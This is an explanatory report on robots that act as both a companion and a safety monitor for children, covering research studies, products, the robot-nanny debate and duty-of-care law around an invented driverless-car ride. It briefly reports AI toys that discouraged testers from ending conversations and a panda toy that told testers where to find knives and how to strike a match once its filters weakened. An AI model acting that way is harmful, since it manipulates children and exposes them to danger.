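# Robots that act as both a child's companion and a child's safety monitor

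## What these robots are and why they are given two jobs

An embodied conversational system is a machine with a physical presence that holds spoken conversations, such as a robot on a shelf, a talking toy or a car cabin with a voice. Companies and researchers have built many such machines for children, and some designs give one machine two jobs. In the companion role, the machine comforts and entertains the child and keeps them company, for example by telling a story on a long drive. In the monitoring role, it detects danger to the child and either acts on it or alerts someone who can.

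For now, people often do the monitoring from a distance. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) described two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking alcohol in a driverless taxi and firing toy guns from it when Waymo disabled the car and alerted the police. Waymo was the operator, the company that runs the service or device while the child uses it.

An invented case shows how the two roles overlap. Mia, who is seven, is riding alone for twelve minutes in her family's driverless car, with a small talking robot on the dashboard. The robot asks whether she is buckled. "Yeah, I did it," she says, and the buckle sensor shows that the belt is latched. Two minutes later she says, "Teddy's got the belt now," which may mean that the belt is no longer holding her.

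As a companion, the robot could easily reply by asking Teddy if he is comfortable, but as a monitor it needs to establish whether Mia is still buckled in. She may have climbed out and buckled the bear into her place, tucked him under a belt she is still wearing, or made up a story. The sensor reads "latched" in all three cases, because the switch detects only a metal tongue in a slot, not who, if anyone, is behind the strap.

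Both of Mia's remarks are safety-relevant statements, meaning things a child says that bear on whether the child is in danger. The first is an assurance, a statement that things are safe. If she really has left the belt, the second is an admission, a statement that something is unsafe.

Mia's belt is her restraint, a term that covers any seat belt, booster seat or harnessed child seat that holds a child in place in a crash. Adults do not always restrain a child properly, even when they are sitting beside the child. The Australian survey *What Are the Restraint Practices, Preferences, and Experiences When Australian Parents Travel* asked parents about rideshare trips with their youngest child. In it, 43 percent reported using an ordinary seat belt, about 10 percent a booster, and about 4 percent no restraint at all. Only 57 percent said that the child was always appropriately restrained. Among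 the rest, the most common reason was that the driver had no child seat or booster, and a third said that they were only going a short way, which would also describe Mia's twelve-minute trip.

### The machines that exist

Most in-car companions began as help for a distracted parent. Zeng, Alam and Bazilinskyy divide in-car agents into voice, virtual and physical agents, and they list comforting children so that the driver can concentrate as one use. In 2013, Hiah and colleagues proposed a robot companion for children in cars as a research design. MIT Media Lab's *Parental Affective Natural Driving Assistant* describes PANDA, a virtual character that moves between a tablet in the front of the car and one in the back. PANDA talks to both the driver and the children, and it entertains and teaches the children so that they turn to it instead of the driver. It was a research project with carmaker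 funding, and its designers had yet to test whether young children would find it believable. Both designs were meant for a car with a parent at the wheel, so neither had to watch over the child.

Honda's Ropot is a palm-sized device that clips to the strap of a child's backpack. A parent sets the route in advance and marks each road crossing. When the child reaches a crossing, the device buzzes as a prompt to stop and look both ways, as Shaw (2020) explained in *Honda's New Robot Buddy Helps Kids Cross Streets Safely*. It also senses approaching vehicles, and the parent can follow the child's position on a phone. Afterwards, the family can check whether the child stopped properly at each crossing, according to The Index Project's *A small robot guiding small kids to a safe walk*. The device is intended for Japanese children who start walking to school at about seven, Mia's age.

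Ropot vibrates but does not converse, so it falls outside the definition of an embodied conversational system. It is still a clear example of the monitoring role, and it is instructive because Honda gave it a friendly face. Shaw supposed that the face was meant to make the device seem more like a friend than a watchdog. SlashGear's *Honda Made A Guardian Angel Robot To Help Kids Avoid Road Accidents* calls it a research and development project, so it belongs with the prototypes.

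The machines families have been buying are toys and small home robots, which are sold for companionship. The Miko 3, a home robot for children aged 5 to 10, tells stories, gives lessons and holds open-ended conversations. Its maker markets it as a "companion" that helps children express their feelings, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026).

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that tests toys every year, has found that such products can go too far as companions. Two of the talking toys in its 2025 tests sometimes discouraged testers from leaving, according to the group's summary quoted by FlowingData (2025). By the 2026 tests, the Miko 3 protested less often than before when testers ended a conversation.

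Another toy in the 2026 round acted as a companion without a working monitor. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes a $120 stuffed panda, made by GoLabs, that listed ten spots in a home where testers might find knives and told them how to strike a match. Its safety filters became less reliable as the conversation went on. An attentive adult would follow up if a child asked where the knives were, but the panda answered as a chatty companion would.

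These toys are real products, but their market was shrinking fast at the start of December 2026. The advocacy group Fairplay counted eight brands, including Miko and GoLabs, whose toys Amazon had removed, though it said Amazon had missed a few. Tangermann (2026) noted in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents* that eBay and other retailers had not followed. Walmart told Giella that it blocks children's AI toys that fail its certification requirements. Two states have gone further. California will halt the manufacture and sale of certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16 for four years, starting on January 1, 2027. New York's five-year halt covers certain toys for children of 12 and younger and starts on February 22. The maker of a dashboard robot like Mia's would have to find out whether it counts as a toy under such laws.

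Voice assistants are also coming to driverless taxis. Waymo has worked on bringing Google's Gemini assistant into its cars. One rider in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) imagined a virtual companion tied to her personal account that would start up when she got into any car and disconnect when she got out. She imagined it for herself, but a parent could easily imagine one for a child.

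### The adult who is no longer in the car

An adult who drives a child somewhere also chats, settles quarrels, glances in the mirror and says "sit down properly". *Compensating for the Absence of a Required Accompanying Person* (2022) pointed out that designers of driverless vehicles had mostly ignored these other tasks. In a driverless vehicle, the software replaces only the driving, so someone or something else still has to provide the company and supervision.

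A group in Braunschweig, Germany, has tried to let parents do part of the monitoring through a phone app. *A Companion App for an Autonomous Family Vehicle* (Brettin, Schräder and colleagues, 2026) describes autoELF, a prototype car meant to let each family member travel without the others. "Companion" in the title refers to the app, which does not keep the child company. The app shows parents where the car is. Planned settings would also let them limit the child to chosen destinations or keep the door shut until a known person is waiting outside. The car is not approved for public roads, so several of these settings are only non-working mock-ups in the app.

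Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could fail. In their example, a parent who wants to send a child to the swimming hall types the wrong street. The car delivers the child to a different district, registers the trip as complete and drives home, with every part of the system working as designed. The child would quite likely have said something on the way, such as "this isn't the pool", and a machine that was listening could have used that to detect the mistake.

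One robot tends to get both jobs for a practical reason. The robot that keeps Mia company already has a microphone, a speaker and her attention, so its designer will be tempted to add the safety check. It is also the only thing in the car that she is likely to tell about Teddy. A map on her mother's phone shows only that the car is moving along the right road at the right speed.

The closest commercial service, Waymo's teen accounts, lets 14- to 17-year-olds ride alone with a parent's permission while the parent follows the trip on a phone. Whether a seven-year-old may also ride alone depends on both local rules and the operator's rules.

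### What parents and children asked for

Few studies have directly tested one machine doing both jobs for a child. Brettin and colleagues searched the research on phone apps for driverless road vehicles and found only one earlier study that dealt with passengers in need of support. They suspect this is because people still think of a car as having a capable driver who can look after everyone else. The field does have two small American studies that asked families what they would want, but neither presented a child with a working companion robot.

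In *Transporting Children in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Tremoulet, Seacrist and colleagues recruited 19 parents of children aged 8 to 16. Each parent drove a simulator by hand, then rode the same route in reverse while the simulator drove itself. Some of their children took only the self-driving trip, sitting in a mock back seat without their parents. The researchers interviewed parents and children separately, then ran focus groups on how old children should be before they stay home, take public transport or a taxi, or ride in a driverless car on their own. The parents thought maturity and good decisions under stress mattered more than age.

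Parents would require two-way audio. They also preferred to have video from inside the car, seat belt checks, automatic locking, secure identification of the passenger and remote access to information about the vehicle. They most feared an unplanned interruption of the trip that left the child unprotected. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Ensuring Safety of Children in Self-driving Vehicles*, written by the lead investigator, adds that parents wanted an alarm if a child was not buckled up, while the children wanted to talk with the car.

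The parents asked for a monitor and the children asked for something to talk to, though the children may have meant little more than voice control. The team next planned a vocabulary of spoken commands and queries that children could learn, which would not include a remark like "Teddy's got the belt now."

The most often repeated finding from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Self-Driving Vehicles and Child Passenger Safety* is that 21 percent of parents would be comfortable letting a child ride alone in a driverless car, compared with 63 percent who were comfortable riding in one either alone or with their child. The study had only 19 parents, so these percentages represent four people and twelve. Even if the 19 had been a random sample of all parents, the true share comfortable with a child riding alone could plausibly be anywhere from under 10 percent to over 40 percent. The wording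 of the question also seems to matter. When asked how they would prefer to transport a child, five of the same 19 chose the driverless car, one more than had said they would be comfortable with a child alone in it.

Nobody in a simulator can end up stranded in the wrong district, and the youngest child was a year older than Mia, so it would be a mistake to rely on the 21 percent. The list of features is more reliable because it records what parents think of when they picture the empty front seat, and it includes a belt check.

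The second study, *Otto* (Ayoub, Mason and colleagues, 2020), used a real car to explore how to design a driverless school bus for children with no adult aboard. It used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. A foam board closed off the front seats of the SUV, and a camera filmed the back. Four children aged 6 to 10 each took a 15-minute ride around their neighborhood in Dearborn, Michigan, believing that a hidden robot was driving. The researchers told them that the robot understood one command, "robot stop", which they should use only if they were scared. Three parents then watched the videos and gave interviews.

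The parents wanted their children to be safe, and the children didn't want to be bored or frightened. One recorded worry was "What if the police pull the car over and there is no driver?" These concerns led to a requirement that covers both roles: "The children should be entertained while remaining safely secured in their seats."

The design has two apps, one for the child and one for the parent. On the child's tablet, an animated character called Otto acts as a companion and offers games, books and videos. Otto also leads to a help screen with buttons for the school, the parents and the emergency services. To reduce false alarms, the child must press the emergency button twice. The parent's app shows the bus on a map and opens a video chat.

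Otto's design doesn't check seat belts, so if a child slipped out of one, a parent would have to be watching the video at that moment to notice. Ayoub and colleagues concluded that Otto made such buses suitable for children, but four children and a set of clickable screens are too little evidence for that conclusion, and no child rode with Otto running. They were more cautious about what should happen when something goes wrong. Parents and children had not settled who should be called for each kind of problem, or how the system should direct a child to the right person.

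## Where the companion role and the monitoring role conflict

The companion and monitoring roles usually support each other. A child who is enjoying a story has less reason to get out of her seat belt, and a calm child is easier to persuade to put it back on. The designers of Otto, the tablet companion for a driverless school bus, counted on this when they asked for children to be both entertained and secured. The roles conflict only at certain moments, and other problems can be mistaken for a conflict.

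Role conflict occurs when doing one role well requires doing the other badly. The test is to list every response the robot could make at that moment and judge each one both as companionship and as monitoring. If some response is good as both, the roles do not conflict, even if the robot does something else. They conflict if each role has a good response but no single response is good for both.

The two roles conflict when a robot has enough processing time and the best available script but still has to do one job less well for the sake of the other. Overload and bad design can look like role conflict. If Mia's robot misses "Teddy's got the belt now" because it is composing the next line of a story, a faster processor would fix the problem without harming the story. If the robot picks up the remark but sounds a buzzer that makes her cry, when a quiet question would have worked just as well,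 the problem is bad design.

The test depends on the equipment, so a new sensor can remove a conflict. With a camera that showed the strap across Mia's chest, the robot could check it without asking her. But she might mind the camera more than the question, which would create a new conflict.

### Four conflicts on Mia's ride

The mildest conflict is over goals. A companion tries to keep the child engaged, but a monitor sometimes has to interrupt. When Mia mentions Teddy, the robot is halfway through a story, and asking about the belt interrupts it. *Ethical Considerations in Designing and Testing Robots for Children in Educational Settings* (Arriaga, Neto and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar balance in classrooms, where a robot has to hold children's interest but can distract them from their work if it is too sociable.

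Xu, Cagiltay and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections*, watched 20 families deal with interruptions. They split each family between two rooms, with a wheeled robot in one and a tablet in the other, while hidden researchers drove the robot. Ten families talked through live video calls, and the other ten shared 30-second clips that the robot filmed. Every family tried both starting the contact themselves and having the robot start it. Five of the ten families with live calls complained that the robot's calls were disruptive, including one in which the mother had just begun reading a book when a call came. None of the families with clips made that complaint.

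The robot rolled up at minutes 2, 9 and 16 regardless of what the family was doing, so Xu and colleagues could not tell whether people disliked being interrupted or only disliked the timing. Better design can fix bad timing. On Mia's ride, the robot could even make the question part of the story by asking whether the belt is around Teddy or around her, which would take only a few seconds. The conflict over goals becomes serious if the maker measures success in minutes of conversation, because every interruption then counts as a loss.

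Loyalty is a harder problem. Suppose Mia adds, "Don't tell Mum." In *Investigating Family Perceptions and Design Preferences for an In-Home Robot* (Cagiltay, Ho and colleagues, 2020), six families with children aged 10 to 12 acted out scenes with a dollhouse, figurines and a switched-off robot. The families pictured the robot either as a companion to play, read and talk with, or as an assistant for cooking, music practice and homework. That kind of assistant helps with a task and has nothing to report, so it is not a monitor.

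Monitoring came up when families discussed privacy. An 11-year-old boy wanted a "trusting companion" and said he could tell the robot things he would never tell a camera. In another family, a 12-year-old suggested giving each user a different level of confidentiality, while his mother wanted a parental mode to monitor what he did with the robot. If a boy wants privacy from his mother and she wants to monitor him, no choice of wording will satisfy both. One boy wanted to be able to mute the robot, which is a fair thing to ask of a companion, but muting Mia's robot would also silence the belt check.

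The operator is a third party with its own interests. It may want to finish the trip on time or keep a recording in case of a lawsuit. Adults seem warier of these robots on a child's behalf than on their own. "I wouldn't buy my kid a robot friend," said one participant in *Is it always watching?* (2025). Most participants had few or no privacy and security concerns about buying a social robot for themselves, but most raised at least one when they imagined a child as its main user.

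The two roles conflict over whether to believe the child, because a friend takes her word and a monitor checks it. Asking a question does no harm in itself. In *On sharing and caring*, an experiment with 293 children aged 7 to 10 who met a small humanoid robot at a science museum, children trusted the robot more when it asked them questions. But the experiment was about forming a relationship and did not test what happens when a robot doubts the answer. On Mia's ride, the trouble starts with the second question, because she has already said "Yeah, I did it," and the only reason to ask again is doubt about her answer.

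The last of the four conflicts is over tone, because the robot must use the same voice to reassure as a companion and to warn as a monitor. *The crying shame of robot nannies* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2010) cites an experiment in which ten-month-olds came to an apparent sheer drop covered by a clear panel. They crawled on if their mothers smiled and nodded, and backed away if their mothers looked fearful. Mia is much older, but she too will probably take a cheerful voice as a sign that nothing is wrong, and may treat a cheerful question about her belt as part of the game. A stern voice could frighten a child who is alone in a moving car. It could also spoil the companionship. An 11-year-old girl in the dollhouse study wanted a robot that "doesn't lecture me about what I am doing wrong." Parents can be warm and firm in the same sentence, and a good script could probably get close.

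### The argument against combining the roles

Better timing and better scripts will shrink the conflicts over goals and tone. The case for keeping the roles apart rests mostly on loyalty and belief, and it runs like this:

1. Companionship depends on trust.
2. Monitoring requires checking on the child and telling someone what the checks find.
3. A child who notices the checking or the telling will trust the machine less, or hide more from it.
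4. So monitoring weakens companionship, and a child who confides less is harder to monitor.

Justifying a rule against combining the roles also requires showing that using two machines would avoid the loss of trust. If Mia knew that a second machine was listening, she might trust her companion no more than she would trust one robot that did both jobs.

In *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, a study of care robots for older people, Jenkins and Draper (2015) suggest that companionship depends on trust. They held 21 focus groups with 123 people in Britain, France and the Netherlands. Some groups consisted of people aged 62 to 95, some of paid carers, and some of relatives and friends who gave care. The groups discussed invented cases. In one, Marie, 78, who has leg ulcers, resists the robot's prompts to move and is not honest with her nurse about how much she moves. In another, Louis, 75,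 who falls regularly, won't let the robot alert his family, who want to reprogram it.

Some older participants thought the robot should tell the nurse, and one said there was otherwise no point in having it. Others called this kind of monitoring "unethical" and "Big Brother-ish". Even so, the older people's groups were the most willing to accept it, which surprised Jenkins and Draper because it was older people's privacy that was at stake.

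Jenkins and Draper argue that any benefit a person gets from a robot's company may be lost once they cannot trust the robot to keep things from the care team. The groups in their study only discussed stories, so the study could not show whether trust would fall. Jenkins and Draper conclude that safety should come before companionship, and they look for gentler ways to monitor. One paid carer suggested that nurse and patient could read the robot's print-out together, which would be less invasive than having the robot announce that the patient had ignored it three times.

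Much of this applies to Mia. Marie gives her nurse a rosy account while a machine in the room holds the data, and Mia could do the same with her mother. The priority on safety applies more strongly to Mia because it was weighed against an adult's right to run his own life. A seven-year-old has no right to ride without a belt, even if Louis may be entitled to fall and pick himself up. Jenkins and Draper's advice to agree the terms of use in advance applies less well, because Mia's mother would do most of the agreeing. They also warn that domineering carers could abuse control over the robot.

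A child needs to trust a robot a great deal to confide in it, but very little to enjoy its stories. All six families in the dollhouse study imagined a playmate, while the idea of a confidant came mainly from one boy. But in a study of interviews on sensitive topics, published in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018), 19 of 39 children were confident that the robot would keep things private and give helpful advice. One child said of having such a robot in the bedroom, "I would tell her everything."

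A robot that monitors a child has to check on her, but it can contact adults rarely and only report what they need to know. If Mia buckles up again when the robot asks, no adult needs to hear about it. If she won't or can't, the robot is useless if it can't reach an adult, but it need only report that the belt is off, not what she said about Teddy or school. Constant reports would also defeat the robot's purpose. Sharkey and Sharkey note that there is little point in a childcare robot if a busy parent has to keep watching its camera feed.

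The closest experiment found mixed results on whether children who notice a robot's monitoring trust it less or hide more from it. In Leite and Lehman's *The Robot Who Knew Too Much*, 28 children aged 4 to 10 each chose two superhero cards and shut them in a treasure chest while the experimenter's back was turned. Radio tags in the cards secretly sent each child's choice to the robot's software. The robot, Jimmy, then told a story. For half the children, it used characters the child had already mentioned, and for the other half, it used the two hidden in the chest the child was holding.

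Every child in the second group noticed. Those aged 7 to 10 reacted more strongly than the younger ones, and girls reacted more negatively than boys. But afterwards the children liked the robot as much as before and were as willing to meet it again. So children can still like a robot after it reveals that it knows too much, at least the first time, when the secret is trivial and nobody gets into trouble. The study measured liking, but a child can like someone and no longer confide in them.

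The evidence that children hide things is more direct, though it is self-reported. In *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023), a study of smart speakers in homes, children aged 8 and 9 were more likely than older ones to tell the device secrets. Those who kept their secrets mostly feared that it could "tell" or "spread" them. One child, however, saw a benefit in telling, because parents "will probably do something about it," whereas Alexa would only offer adverts. *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies* (2025) asked teenagers about an imagined AI note-taker in the doctor's office. One worried that its notes would reach parents through the doctor, a fear that could keep some patients from being fully honest.

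Families may also see a robot as a monitor when its designers meant only to help them keep in touch. In the two-room study, 14 of the 20 families brought up monitoring or supervision, and some compared the robot to a security camera or a baby monitor. One father felt "some sort of a being there that's watching you". All ten families with recorded clips raised the subject, but only four of the ten with live calls did. Xu and colleagues had assigned families to the two groups at random, and chance alone would produce such an uneven split only about one time in a hundred, although they compared many themes and some gaps were bound to appear. A plausible explanation is that a live call shows a parent's face, while a robot that films and rolls away looks like surveillance.

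Families in an earlier round of visits to six homes had shown the same unease about who is in charge. They mostly wanted the robot to stay in the background, and one father said the family should be the ones to switch on a "grandpa robot" for a remote relative. Xu and colleagues recommend "negotiated visibility", in which the child can see when the robot is recording and can pause or refuse it. That would suit video clips and private conversation, but it can't apply to the belt check, because Mia may most want to pause the check when she has climbed out.

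Older children in the study seemed more sensitive to uninvited filming than younger ones, which fits the smart speaker results. The claim that a child who notices the monitoring will hide more is therefore stronger for a twelve-year-old than for a seven-year-old. Hiding the monitor from Mia would protect her trust by deceiving her. Sharkey and Sharkey object to covertly monitoring a child who thinks she is alone with her "robot friend", though they accept that parents may listen through a baby alarm.

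The argument works against a robot that promises to keep secrets while monitoring the child, but it has little force against a storyteller that openly checks seat belts. Before the car moves, Mia's robot could tell her that it will ask about her belt and call Mum if the belt stays off. She might confide in it a little less, but she would know that it was monitoring her as well as telling her stories.

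### Parents, nannies and lifeguards do both

People often combine these roles, so the conflict can't be as deep as the argument implies. A father reading to his daughter in the back seat can stop to check her seat belt and then carry on, and she still tells him her secrets. A nanny does the same for pay, and a lifeguard can joke with children and later order them out of the water.

The usual reply is that a robot lacks these adults' authority, judgment and lasting relationship with the child. Authority is the easiest of the three to give a robot. Mia accepts orders from her father because he is responsible for her, and a nanny's authority comes from the parents. A robot's could too, if Mia's mother told her, "When it asks about your belt, that's me asking." One mother in the dollhouse study wanted a ranking in which the parents' word "goes no matter what".

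In *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, Sharkey and Sharkey point out that a duty to keep someone safe does not justify every way of doing so, since a straitjacket in a padded room would keep anyone safe. A carer should take sharp knives away from a young child, but would be wrong to pounce on an elderly person who opened a knife drawer, unless that person was suicidal. They argued that robots follow rules well but read intentions badly, and that programmers could never foresee enough dangers, though this argument about robots' judgment is now dated.

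That was a fair account of machines running on hand-written rules. A current language model can easily work out that "Teddy's got the belt now" might mean the child is unbelted. It is less certain that a product will do so every time, since one stuffed toy gave testers a list of places to find knives.

A parent's lasting relationship with a child is the hardest thing for a robot to copy. A father who snaps at his daughter in the car is there at bedtime to make up. Children can feel that they have a history with a machine, and a ten-year-old who took a robotic doll home for several weeks said, "Our relationship, it grows bigger." But the maker can change the doll's behavior with an update, or go out of business. The lifeguard hardly knows most of the swimmers, but his standing and judgment are enough for his job. He is also not much of a companion, because if he got absorbed in a game with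 one child, he would be neglecting the others. His example supports a friendly monitor more than it supports a confidant who also monitors.

Some professions restrict double roles even for people who have standing and judgment. A psychologist who has both a professional role and another role with the same person, such as therapist and employer, is in what psychologists call a dual or multiple relationship. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists may have some of these relationships but should avoid a second role that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, competence or effectiveness, or that risks exploiting or harming the other person. When a law or an institution requires them to play two roles in a court case, the code calls for them to explain at the start what each role involves and how far confidentiality goes.

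Mia's robot would do poorly on some of these tests if its maker were careless. A maker that profits from long conversations has a reason to make the robot lenient about belt checks, which threatens objectivity. A child who hides things makes the monitor less effective. Using her confidences to sell her things would be exploitation. An honest explanation at the start would help with the hiding but wouldn't change the company's incentives. The comparison is also limited because a psychologist with a conflict can usually refer the client to a colleague, but Mia has nobody else in the car.

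### The robot nanny debate

Sharkey and Sharkey saw early that combining the two roles was the selling point. In their account, parents will trust a childcare robot only if it keeps children from physical harm and children want to spend time with it. A robot that meets both conditions lets a parent stay away much longer than a video would. They feared that young children would spend most of their time with machines.

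Sharkey and Sharkey inferred from indirect evidence that a child could bond with a robot that cannot give what healthy attachment requires. Children in Romanian institutions had fallen far behind children who moved to foster families. Baby monkeys raised with cloth-covered dummy mothers clung to them for comfort but still grew up disturbed. Over five months, toddlers at a day care center had come to treat a small humanoid robot somewhat like a peer. Sharkey and Sharkey also worried that a robot might physically stop a child because it mistakenly detected danger, and they imagined one taking away doughnuts to prevent obesity.

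They conceded that they had no direct experimental support, and that occasional use might do no more harm than a few hours of television. Their main concern was children up to five who are cared for almost entirely by robots, which is a very different situation from a seven-year-old's twelve-minute ride.

*Interaction Studies* published their article in 2010 with replies from other researchers. In one reply, *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, Bryson expected robots to complement human care and parents to treat them much as they treat television. Part of her reasoning was that companies, to avoid liability for harm to children, would sell the robots as toys or monitoring devices and play down what they could do. She did worry that some children might come to prefer machines to people because machines are more predictable.

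David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić objected that the children in their studies, aged 5 to 15, quickly saw that a robot was less socially intelligent than a person. Sharkey and Sharkey (2010), in *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, replied that their argument never depended on children believing otherwise. People respond to puppets and cartoons as if they were alive, and a robot that moves and talks by itself strengthens this tendency. Sharkey and Sharkey did change their view of how robot nannies would come into use. They now thought it more likely that parents would start with short sessions and lengthen them under the pressure of long working hours than that false advertising would persuade them.

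Bryson correctly predicted that companies would sell these machines as toys, but she expected them to make modest claims, and the marketing of the Miko 3 shows that they have not always done so thus far. She also warned manufacturers that legislators might ban robots over very rare cases of neglect or misuse, and California and New York are about to halt sales of some companion toys.

For Mia, the gradual route is the more realistic danger. If twelve-minute rides go well, they can become half-hour rides, and then rides followed by a wait in a parking lot. Bryson's reassurance also depended on there always being "someone responsible near enough to handle emergencies", and Mia's mother, who is responsible for her, is not in the car.

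## Who owes the child a duty of safety

Mia's mother is still responsible for her after the car door closes, but for twelve minutes she can't see or reach Mia's seat belt. The companies behind the car and the robot have sensors in the cabin and can speak to Mia. How much of the mother's responsibility they share depends largely on the duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care to protect others from foreseeable harm. A person or company that breaches this duty and so causes an injury is negligent and usually has to pay compensation.

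Under American and English law, people generally have no duty to protect strangers. A driver who sees a child climbing around unbelted in a car in the next lane generally doesn't have to do anything about it. A duty to protect a child needs a basis, such as being the child's parent, carrying the child as a passenger, having created the danger, or having taken on the job of protecting the child.

A duty of safety also raises three separate questions: who must prevent harm, who must notice it coming, and who answers for it afterwards. A father driving his daughter has all three jobs. He buckles her in, checks on her in the mirror, and pays the fine if a police officer finds her unbuckled. On Mia's ride, these jobs are divided. Her mother should make sure she is buckled before the car leaves, but two minutes later only the robot is in a position to notice that Teddy may have the belt. If Mia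 is hurt, the robot can't answer for it because it is not a legal person. It owns nothing and can't be sued, so a court has to trace its failure back to a parent, an operator or a manufacturer.

### From the robot back to people

Parents have the broadest duty. They must supervise a child as a reasonable parent would. A mother who sends a seven-year-old off in a car with only a robot could breach that duty before the trip starts, however good the robot is. Children rarely sue their parents, so the authorities mostly enforce this duty through laws on neglect and endangerment.

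The operator of Mia's robot must use reasonable care in running the servers, sending updates and deciding when to alert her mother. California's Civil Code sets a higher standard for anyone who carries people "for reward," who must use the utmost care for their safety. That standard applies to a driverless taxi company, but not to the family car, which carries Mia for free.

A manufacturer has to make its products reasonably safe for the people it can expect to use them, including children. In much of the United States, an injured person can also win a lawsuit by showing that the product was defective, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Carmakers overlooked children when they introduced air bags in the mid-1990s. According to Safe Kids Worldwide, a child-safety organization, these air bags were meant to protect adults and killed more than 100 children, although experts had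 recognized the risk as early as the 1970s. The maker of a talking robot can just as easily foresee that a child will say something important in an odd way.

Some software companies have argued that their software is not a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims about the design of Character.AI's chatbot go ahead. A robot fixed to a dashboard looks even more like a product than a chatbot does.

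More than one of these parties can be liable for the same injury. Most US states divide the fault among them, so a company generally can't escape liability just by showing that a parent was also careless.

### Taking on the job of protection

A robot company that would otherwise owe a child no duty may owe one because it offered to look after her. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, covers this in two sections. Section 323 applies to someone who undertakes to protect another person. Section 324A applies to someone who does a job for one person that is needed to protect another. Both sections require reasonable care, even from someone who does the job for free and had no duty to take it on.

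*Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955) is a well-known example. A barge ran aground off Louisiana, allegedly because the light in an island lighthouse had gone out. Captains steer by such lights, so a failed light can be worse than none. The US Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse there, but that once it ran one and sailors relied on it, it had to take care to keep the light working, to find out if it failed, and to repair it or warn people.

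Section 324A fits Mia's robot better, because her mother buys the service and Mia is the person it protects. Suppose that the maker sells the robot as "watching over your child on every ride", and that it treats "Teddy's got the belt now" as a joke. The car brakes hard, and Mia hits the seat in front. Her claim would have to get through five steps:

1. The company took on a protective service. A belt check that runs on every ride is good evidence of this, and the slogan adds to it. A claim against the maker of a robot sold only to tell stories would probably fail here.
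2. The company should have recognized that the service was necessary to protect someone. This is easy to show for a belt check on a child who is riding alone.
3. The company failed to take reasonable care. One missed remark doesn't prove that. The two sides would argue about whether a careful company would have tested the robot on the indirect things seven-year-olds say, and they could use engineering safety standards as evidence.
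4. The failure increased Mia's risk, or the company had taken over a duty that her mother owed her, or Mia or her mother relied on the service.
5. The failure caused the injury. If Mia would have ignored the robot's question and stayed out of the belt anyway, the company's carelessness made no difference.

At the fourth step, reliance is probably the easiest to prove. Parents in the Philadelphia simulator study wanted seat belt checks in any car that would carry their child alone. A mother who bought a robot with a belt check and then let her daughter travel alone could easily say that she did so because she had the robot. Mia might rely on the robot too. If it usually speaks up about the belt, she could take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

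Increased risk is harder to show. If the robot misses a loose belt, Mia is no worse off than she would be in a car without a robot, unless the robot tells her the belt is secure. The argument about her mother's duty depends on whether the company took over checking the belt or only helped with it, and some courts require a complete takeover.

The duty covers only what the company has undertaken to do. A company that offers to check a child's seat belt has not offered to notice that the child is choking. A vague promise to "watch over" a child is therefore riskier for the company than a precise one, and worse for the parent, who needs to know what the robot won't do.

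### What a disclaimer can do

Suppose the box also carries the line "Not a substitute for adult supervision." This could help the company by weakening the claim of reliance. If Mia's mother had read before the ride that the robot often misses an undone belt, she would have had less reason to rely on it. But a company that sells a robot for children who travel alone contradicts itself if it then tells buyers that an adult must supervise, and a jury might well give more weight to the selling point than to the warning.

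The company might instead ask Mia's mother to agree in advance not to sue. The California Supreme Court considered such an agreement in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), after a 14-year-old girl with epilepsy drowned at a city summer camp, although the camp had assigned a counselor to watch her. Her mother had signed a form releasing the city from claims of negligence. The court held that the release could not cover gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care. A release can still cover ordinary negligence in California. In a 2006 case about a skate park, New Jersey's highest court went further and refused to let a parent sign away a child's future claims against a commercial recreation business.

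Disclaimers protect sellers even less against a claim that a new product was defective and injured someone. American courts generally don't let sellers use a contract to avoid that liability. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must have in their national law by December 9, 2026, expressly bars such contract terms and counts software as a product.

A disclaimer therefore changes the result mostly when it tells a parent something true and specific in time for her to act on it.

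### Who has to buckle the child

Laws on child restraint usually place the duty on the driver. California's Vehicle Code prohibits a "parent, legal guardian, or driver" from transporting a child under eight without securing the child in a car seat or booster in the back seat. Children who are at least 4 feet 9 inches tall are exempt. Mia is seven and almost certainly needs a booster, so a latched belt alone would not make her ride legal.

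It is unclear how a child-seat law applies when a child rides alone in a driverless car. A mother who buckles her daughter in and stays behind may or may not be "transporting" her. Some states have rewritten their traffic laws so that someone still counts as the driver. A Texas law from 2017 treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, whether or not that owner is in the car. Combined with an ordinary child-seat law, this could make a company responsible for a seat belt that none of its staff can reach. If the car belongs to a family, the family and the manufacturer might also dispute which of them owns the driving system.

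A consortium set up by Safe Kids Worldwide examined the consequences of each way of assigning the duty. If the law gives it to a responsible adult inside the car, children who use child restraints can't travel alone. If the adult may leave once the child is properly buckled, or if the law is unclear, legislators need to write further rules. Without them, Mia's mother could do everything right at the curb, and nobody would have a clear duty when the belt came off two minutes later.

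The consortium recommended that legislators decide whether children may ride alone and, if so, under what conditions. These might include a minimum age and effective monitoring or communication systems in the car. Besides seat belts, the consortium was concerned that a child might have to get out of the restraint, leave the car safely and wait for help after a breakdown or crash, and that a young child would struggle to deal with a medical emergency.

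The consortium also reviewed surveys of parents. In one from 2018, 7 percent said they would definitely use an automated vehicle to transport their child without another adult, and another 52 percent were hesitant. Many parents may therefore be waiting to see what the law and carmakers treat as normal.

North Carolina settled part of this in 2017, when it barred parents and guardians from knowingly letting a child under 12 occupy a moving, fully automated vehicle unless someone aged 18 or older is supervising. That would rule out Mia's ride, even in her family's own car, because a robot is not a person.

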